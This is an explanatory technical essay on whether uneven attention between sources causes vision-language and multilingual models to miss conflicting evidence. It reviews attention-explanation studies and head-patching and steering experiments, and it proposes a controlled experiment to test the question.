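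The strength of the evidence also affects which source a model follows. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) degraded texts and images separately and found that models shifted towards whichever was more reliable, with an added bias towards one of the two. A rule that combined reliability and bias also predicted their choices for new combinations. The paper attributes much of the apparent preference for text to the text being stronger evidence. The remaining bias could come from attention, later processing, or both.

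If a model works this way, changing its attention would make it report some of the conflicts it had previously left unreported, but not all of them. This is roughly what happened in Wu and colleagues' best result.

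## What would show that the attention split is the cause?

To show that an uneven attention split causes a model to overlook a source, someone has to change the split and see whether the answer changes. There are several ways to do this, and they prove different things. Researchers debated the same problem for much simpler models in 2019, and most of the difficulties they raised still apply.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

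When *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) was published, researchers often explained a model's decision with a map of its attention weights. If a model judged a film review negative and gave the word "waste" a large weight, they took "waste" to be the reason. Jain and Wallace tested this by changing the weights in trained models and keeping everything else fixed.

Jain and Wallace first shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times and recorded how much the output changed. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The model gave one negative review a score of 0.01, where 1 is the most positive. The score stayed at 0.01 when the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and shuffling changed it by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace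 found many such cases in every dataset and concluded that a map of the weights doesn't show why a model made its prediction.

They suspected that the cause was information mixing between words. Their main models read a text word by word in both directions before applying attention, so the vector at "was" could already contain information from "waste". In simpler models without this mixing, the weights agreed much better with other measures of a word's importance. The main exception was the task of recognising patients with diabetes from hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words clearly indicated the diagnosis.

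Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of moving them. They set the largest weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1, because otherwise the combined vector would shrink in a way that never occurred in training. Removing the item with the largest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one. But in a model that attends to whole sentences, removing the top sentence left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of documents on each of four datasets. Redundancy may partly explain this, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences.

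They also removed items one at a time, in ranked order, until the decision changed. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed words before attention, more than half of the documents needed fewer removals when the ranking was based on gradients (how sensitive the decision is to each weight) than when it was based on the weights themselves.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied mainly to Jain and Wallace, who had picked new attention weights for each text separately. A trained model computes these weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the network, so Jain and Wallace hadn't shown that any model would produce the weights they picked. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a decision can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first.

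They then trained models that gave every word the same attention weight. On two news tasks, F1 (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Changing the weights has little effect when a task doesn't need attention. On the diabetes task, F1 fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

Finally, they trained whole models to make the same predictions with different weights, and gave each set of weights to a simple network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On a task about types of anaemia, though, the original and alternative weights did equally well.

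### What carries over to current models

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that this debate mostly concerned small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Current models have many heads in many layers, and changing one layer alters what later layers attend to. If an experimenter changes one head and nothing happens, other heads may have compensated, so a negative result is weaker evidence than it was in 2019.

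Mixing remains a problem, because the residual stream at "people" can hold some of the information from "5,000". Redundancy probably matters less, because each protest report may state its figure only once. That makes the case more like the diabetes notes than the film reviews, so changes in attention should have more effect. *The elephant in the interpretability room* also describes a training method that reduces the attention weights on chosen words while the model still relies on them, so a model can rely heavily on a word that has a small weight.

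Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to current experiments. If we force an attention split that the model would never produce, the result shows what the model can do under that split, which may have little to do with why it originally failed.

### Four ways to intervene

| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What a changed answer shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Raises or lowers the attention on a source | Attention to the source can affect the answer | Whether the original amount caused the failure |
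| Masking | Hides a source from attention | The model was using the source | Whether it was using the source too little |
| Ablating heads | Sets the output of some heads to zero | Those heads contribute to the answer | Whether their weights or the information they carry is responsible |
| Patching | Replaces a head's output with its output from another run | The difference between the runs at that head matters | The same |

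Reweighting comes closest to testing the attention hypothesis, but raising attention can restore a behaviour even if low attention didn't cause its loss. Suppose the second report gets an attention mass of 0.10 whether or not the two reports share a language. When they do, 0.10 is enough for the model to notice the conflict. When they don't, the model needs 0.25 because the claims are harder to match. Raising the mass to 0.25 would make the model report the conflict, even though it had missed the conflict because of the harder matching and not because of a drop in attention. This could partly explain why adding attention helped in Wu and colleagues' work, although they also measured a smaller contribution from the neglected source.

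How the weights are changed also matters. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested models on pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a wolf howling at the sun. They selected 20 attention heads that favoured what the picture showed and 20 that favoured what the model had learned in training. In the first group they multiplied the weights on the image by $1-\lambda$, and in the second they multiplied the weights on the text by $1+\lambda$. They could steer the models' answers towards either the picture or the knowledge from training.

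But their formula changes the weights after the softmax and doesn't rescale them. If a head gives 0.6 to the image and 0.4 to the text, setting $\lambda=0.5$ lowers the image's weight to 0.3, so its share falls from 60% to about 43%. The weights then sum to 0.7, so the head also writes less in total. Either change could affect the answer. Serrano and Smith rescaled their weights to avoid this problem.

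### Why masking can mislead

Masking can test whether the second source affects the answer. If we hide the second protest report and the probability of "2,000" stays the same, the report had no influence on that probability. If the probability changes, the model was using the report, even if the answer never mentioned it.

Masking risks creating an input unlike anything in training. Liu demonstrated this with the hidden codes. In one condition, neutral filler surrounded the statement that gave the code. In another, Liu masked the same filler but kept every remaining token at its original position. The start of the input stayed visible, so the model still had its usual attention sink.

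At 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy at all. Across three kinds of filler, the model got 96% to 99% right with the filler visible and 48% to 54% with it hidden. So the model did worse when it had less text to distract it. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps that hidden text leaves in the position numbers, because the model never sees such gaps in training.

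Larger gaps reduced accuracy more. With numbers as filler, accuracy under masking was 93% at 8,000 tokens, 73% at 24,000 and 52% at 32,000. Accuracy fell much less for the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. Hiding a 150-token news report is therefore probably safe, but hiding most of a long chat history may not be. One sensible control is to hide an unrelated text of the same length in the same place. Another is to replace the source with neutral text, which leaves no gap.

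### Heads that push towards and against a false premise

Patching avoids unnatural values of this kind, because the replacement comes from a real run of the same model. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* used it on questions that assume something false about a picture, such as the presence of an object that isn't there. Each question has a partner without the false assumption. The experimenters ran the model on both and measured how strongly it favoured the false answer:

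$$\mathcal L=\log p(\text{false answer})-\log p(\text{true answer}).$$

They then replaced one head's output in the run with the false premise with its output from the run with the neutral question. If $\mathcal L$ fell, the head's original output had been pushing the model towards the false answer, and if $\mathcal L$ rose, away from it. They averaged the effect over 256 examples and repeated this for every head in five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

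In all five models, the driving effects added up to more than the resisting effects, by a factor of 1.51 on average. The resisting effects were more concentrated, with the top five resisting heads accounting for 27.2% of their total on average, compared with 14.0% for the top five driving heads. Both groups of heads were mostly in the middle and late layers.

This imbalance is in the heads' effects, and it doesn't mean text got 1.51 times as much attention as the image. A driving head could attend mostly to the image and still push towards the false answer. Patching replaces a head's whole output, which depends on both where it attends and what information it takes from there. To isolate the split, the experimenters would have to transfer only the attention weights.

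We might also expect a ratio above 1 from the way the test works. Suppose the false premise raises $\mathcal L$ by 2 compared with the neutral question. If the effects of single heads roughly add up to the total, the driving effects must exceed the resisting ones by about 2, for instance 6 against 4, however the model divides its attention. Effects don't add up exactly in a real network, but the ratio may still show little more than that the false premise raised $\mathcal L$.

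The ablations are more informative. The experimenters set the outputs of the top driving heads to zero (30 to 64 heads, depending on the model) and let the model answer normally. Every model then followed the false premise less often. Removing the resisting heads had the opposite effect, and removing equal numbers of both gave a result in between. Removing the same number of random heads changed little, so the improvement depended on which heads were removed.

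Some driving heads also have useful functions, so for a practical version of the method, the experimenters trained a detector and switched off the driving heads only when it detected a conflict. The table gives each model's rate of following the false premise and its accuracy on the neutral questions.

| Model | False premise followed, unchanged | Driving heads always off | Off when detector signals | Accuracy on neutral questions, unchanged | Accuracy with detector |
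|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% | 24.1% | 78.2% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% | 71.9% | 70.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% | 46.8% | 73.5% | 68.8% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% | 56.9% |

InternVL3 and LLaVA lost the most accuracy, about 5 and 6 points, even though the detector was meant to leave neutral questions alone. Removing the heads also made models less likely to accept false premises about an object's properties or its relation to other objects, so the heads were not specific to missing objects.

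These results show that certain heads help a false premise to win, but not that those heads divide their attention badly. Masking early heads in Jiao and colleagues' study couldn't show this either, for the same reason. Setting a head's output to zero is also less natural than patching. The experimenters tried replacing it with the head's average output, but the models then wrote unstable text.

### Steering selected heads

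In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used patching to find attention heads, then changed only where those heads attend. They ran the model on a picture with a contradicting text, on the picture alone, and on the text alone. They copied each head's output from the two single-source runs into the run with both sources, and scored heads highly if they could move the answer in both directions. Ten examples were enough to find these heads.

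They raised the attention scores of the source they wanted the model to follow and lowered those of the other source. They did this in the 30 heads with the highest scores, out of more than 1,000. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on one of their four conflict benchmarks.

| Heads changed | Gave the image's answer when steered to the image | Gave the text's answer when steered to the text |
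|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| 30 random heads | 47.5% | 44.6% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers | 54.8% | 50.6% |
| The 30 selected heads | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| All heads | 77.1% | 86.7% |

This is strong evidence that attention in a small set of heads can determine which source a model follows. The heads found on one benchmark also worked on the other three.

In the top head, however, Pan and colleagues added 30 to the chosen source's scores and subtracted 30 from the other's, which multiplied the ratio of their weights by $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$. This left the other source with almost no weight in that head. The experiment therefore shows what happens when important heads stop attending to a source, but not whether a split of 6 to 1 is enough to cause an error. It also measured success by how often the model gave the chosen source's answer, so a model with a perfect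 score would have overlooked the other source every time.

The control that changed the 30 heads with the lowest scores, which had no effect, may also be weaker than it looks. The formula multiplies each head's change by its own score, and many heads probably score zero. If the control used the same formula, those heads may have attended exactly as before. For the same reason, changing "all heads" may have left most of them nearly untouched, which would explain why it worked about as well as changing 30.

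### Redistributing attention across all heads

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, got a very different result when they changed every attention head. They studied the tendency of some models to answer "yes" to almost any yes-or-no question about a picture. In such models, the tokens before the image, including the start token and the system prompt, often receive more than 70% of the attention. Chan and colleagues moved attention away from one part of the input and divided it among the other parts in proportion to the attention each already had. For example, if the system tokens, image and question have 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the attention, moving all of the system tokens' share gives the image 0.67 and the question 0.33.

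In LLaVA-1.5-7B, moving 10%, 20% or 30% of a part's attention in all heads mostly lowered accuracy, and moving more than 30% tended to make the model stop working properly. Moving all of it in one quarter of the layers at a time always did harm in layers 1 to 16 and brought no consistent gain in layers 17 to 24. Nearly all the improvements came from layers 25 to 32.

Attention sinks may explain much of the harm. For example, when nothing in the input is useful to a head, it might put 0.95 of its attention on the start token. Moving 30% of that to the rest of the input raises the rest from 0.05 to 0.335, almost seven times as much. The head was contributing almost nothing, but now it adds a large amount of irrelevant content. The constant that Wu and colleagues add changes such a head much less.

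Harm from changing all heads doesn't refute the attention hypothesis, since it may come from heads that were working well. It does suggest that experimenters should leave the attention on sinks unchanged. The questions also didn't involve two conflicting sources, and the results varied by model. The gains were inconsistent in LLaVA-1.5-13B and never exceeded 0.5% in Qwen2-VL-7B.

Another reason for caution is that Chan and colleagues' successful change may have worked partly by making the model answer "yes" less often. They moved attention in the last eight layers from the system tokens to the image and question, which raised accuracy on HallusionBench, a test with many misleading pictures, from 45.6% to 53.3%. (Removing the attention without redirecting it left accuracy at 45.7%.) "Yes" answers fell from 89.8% to 59.6%, closer to the correct share of 42.2%. But on MME, a set of more general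 questions, "yes" answers also fell, from 42.3% to 29.0%, although half of the correct answers were "yes", and accuracy dropped from 79.0% to 72.8%.

The change therefore made the model say "no" more often, whether or not "no" was right. A similar shift could have produced some of the gain in Wu and colleagues' image test.

### A decisive test

A better experiment would give the neglected source as much attention as it gets when the model notices the conflict. Wu and colleagues' 400 English–Chinese pairs and their same-language versions would provide most of the material. An experimenter could ask an open model a plain question about each pair and allow a free-form answer, so that nothing in the task prevents the model from reporting the conflict.

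To measure the natural split for each pair, the experimenter records each head's attention mass on both reports, at every token of the question and at the last token of the prompt. These positions correspond across versions because the question is always the same. Each pair should appear in both orders.

**Set the split to its value in the matched pair.** Suppose a head gives the English report 0.30 and the Chinese one 0.05, a total of $M=0.35$. In the English–English version of the same pair, the second report gets a share $r=0.4$ of the attention on the two reports. The new masses are then

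$$m_1'=(1-r)M=0.21,\qquad m_2'=rM=0.14.$$

To get there, the experimenter multiplies every weight on the English report by 0.7 and every weight on the Chinese one by 2.8. The other 0.65 of the attention, including any on the attention sink, stays the same, and all the weights still sum to 1. The experimenter can leave alone any heads that give the two reports almost no attention, because their ratios mean little and correcting them could require very large factors.

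The target comes from the model's own behaviour on nearly the same input, which partly answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. It also guards against overcorrection. Extra attention also helped with Wu and colleagues' same-language pairs, so an arbitrary increase could improve results on the mixed pairs more than an equal split would, and the test would then overstate attention's role. The experimenter should repeat the test with the Chinese–Chinese version as the target, since the two versions may have different splits.

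**A control should move the same amount of attention to an irrelevant text.** Every input should also contain an unrelated paragraph of similar length. In the example, matching moves 0.09 of the head's attention from the English report to the Chinese one. The control moves that 0.09 to the unrelated paragraph instead. If the model then reports as many conflicts as it does after matching, the extra attention to the Chinese report didn't cause the improvement. Weakening the English report, or disturbing the model in general, would have been enough.

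To check for false alarms, the experimenter makes the same changes in English–Chinese pairs that agree. If matching raises the detection rate on conflicting pairs from 10% to 30%, reports of conflict on agreeing pairs should rise by much less than 20 points.

Finally, the experimenter repeats the test, matching the split in only the first, middle or last third of the layers. The three gains don't have to add up to the gain from changing all layers, because earlier changes alter what later heads attend to. But if matching the split in the middle third alone gives 18 of the 20 points, a skew in the early layers is probably not the main problem.

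If matching the attention changes nothing, that result needs a check. The experimenter could give the Chinese report nearly all the attention in the same heads and at the same positions. If the model still answers from the English report, the intervention isn't reaching the computation that produces the answer, so the test can't show whether the attention split is the cause.

### How much of the gap attention explains

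Suppose the model reports 50% of the conflicts in same-type pairs and 10% in mixed pairs, and that matching the split raises the second figure to 30%. Attention then accounts for

$$\frac{30-10}{50-10}=\frac12$$

of the gap. The other half would have to come from something else, such as the difficulty of matching claims across languages. The calculation also leaves out the 50% of conflicts that the model misses in same-type pairs. Uneven attention might contribute to those too, but matching mixed pairs to same-type pairs can't reveal it.

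The experimenter should also run the test in reverse and impose the uneven split from the mixed pair on the same-type pair. This addresses the radio problem more directly, because it tests whether low attention is enough to make a model miss a conflict that it would otherwise report. The four results might look like this:

| | Split from the same-type pair | Split from the mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
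| Same-type pair | 50% | 35% |
| Mixed pair | 30% | 10% |

In these invented figures, the uneven split causes a drop of 15 points in same-type pairs and 20 in mixed ones, so attention explains 38% or 50% of the gap, depending on which type of pair is used to measure its effect. The larger drop in mixed pairs would make sense if a model needs to pay more attention to a source when its claims are harder to match. Both percentages are valid, and a study should report both.

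With 400 pairs, a gain of 20 points would be uncertain by roughly 4 or 5 points either way, so an estimate of 0.5 could easily be 0.4 or 0.6. Results for individual pairs would also be informative, because if the split is the cause, matching should help most in the pairs where the split was furthest from the target. If the gains are unrelated to the size of the correction, something else about the intervention is probably responsible.

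Equal attention doesn't guarantee equal contributions, because Chinese tokens may have shorter value vectors. A second version of the test could match the norms of the two sources' contributions instead of their attention masses. If that closed much more of the gap, the problem would lie partly in what the heads take from each source, not only in how they divide their attention.

The test is harder to apply to images. An English paragraph and its Chinese translation have fairly similar numbers of tokens, but a picture can have thirty times as many as its caption, and some of those tokens are attention sinks. The share of attention that a second caption gets in a text–text pair may therefore be a poor target for a picture. An experimenter would have to try several targets to see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.
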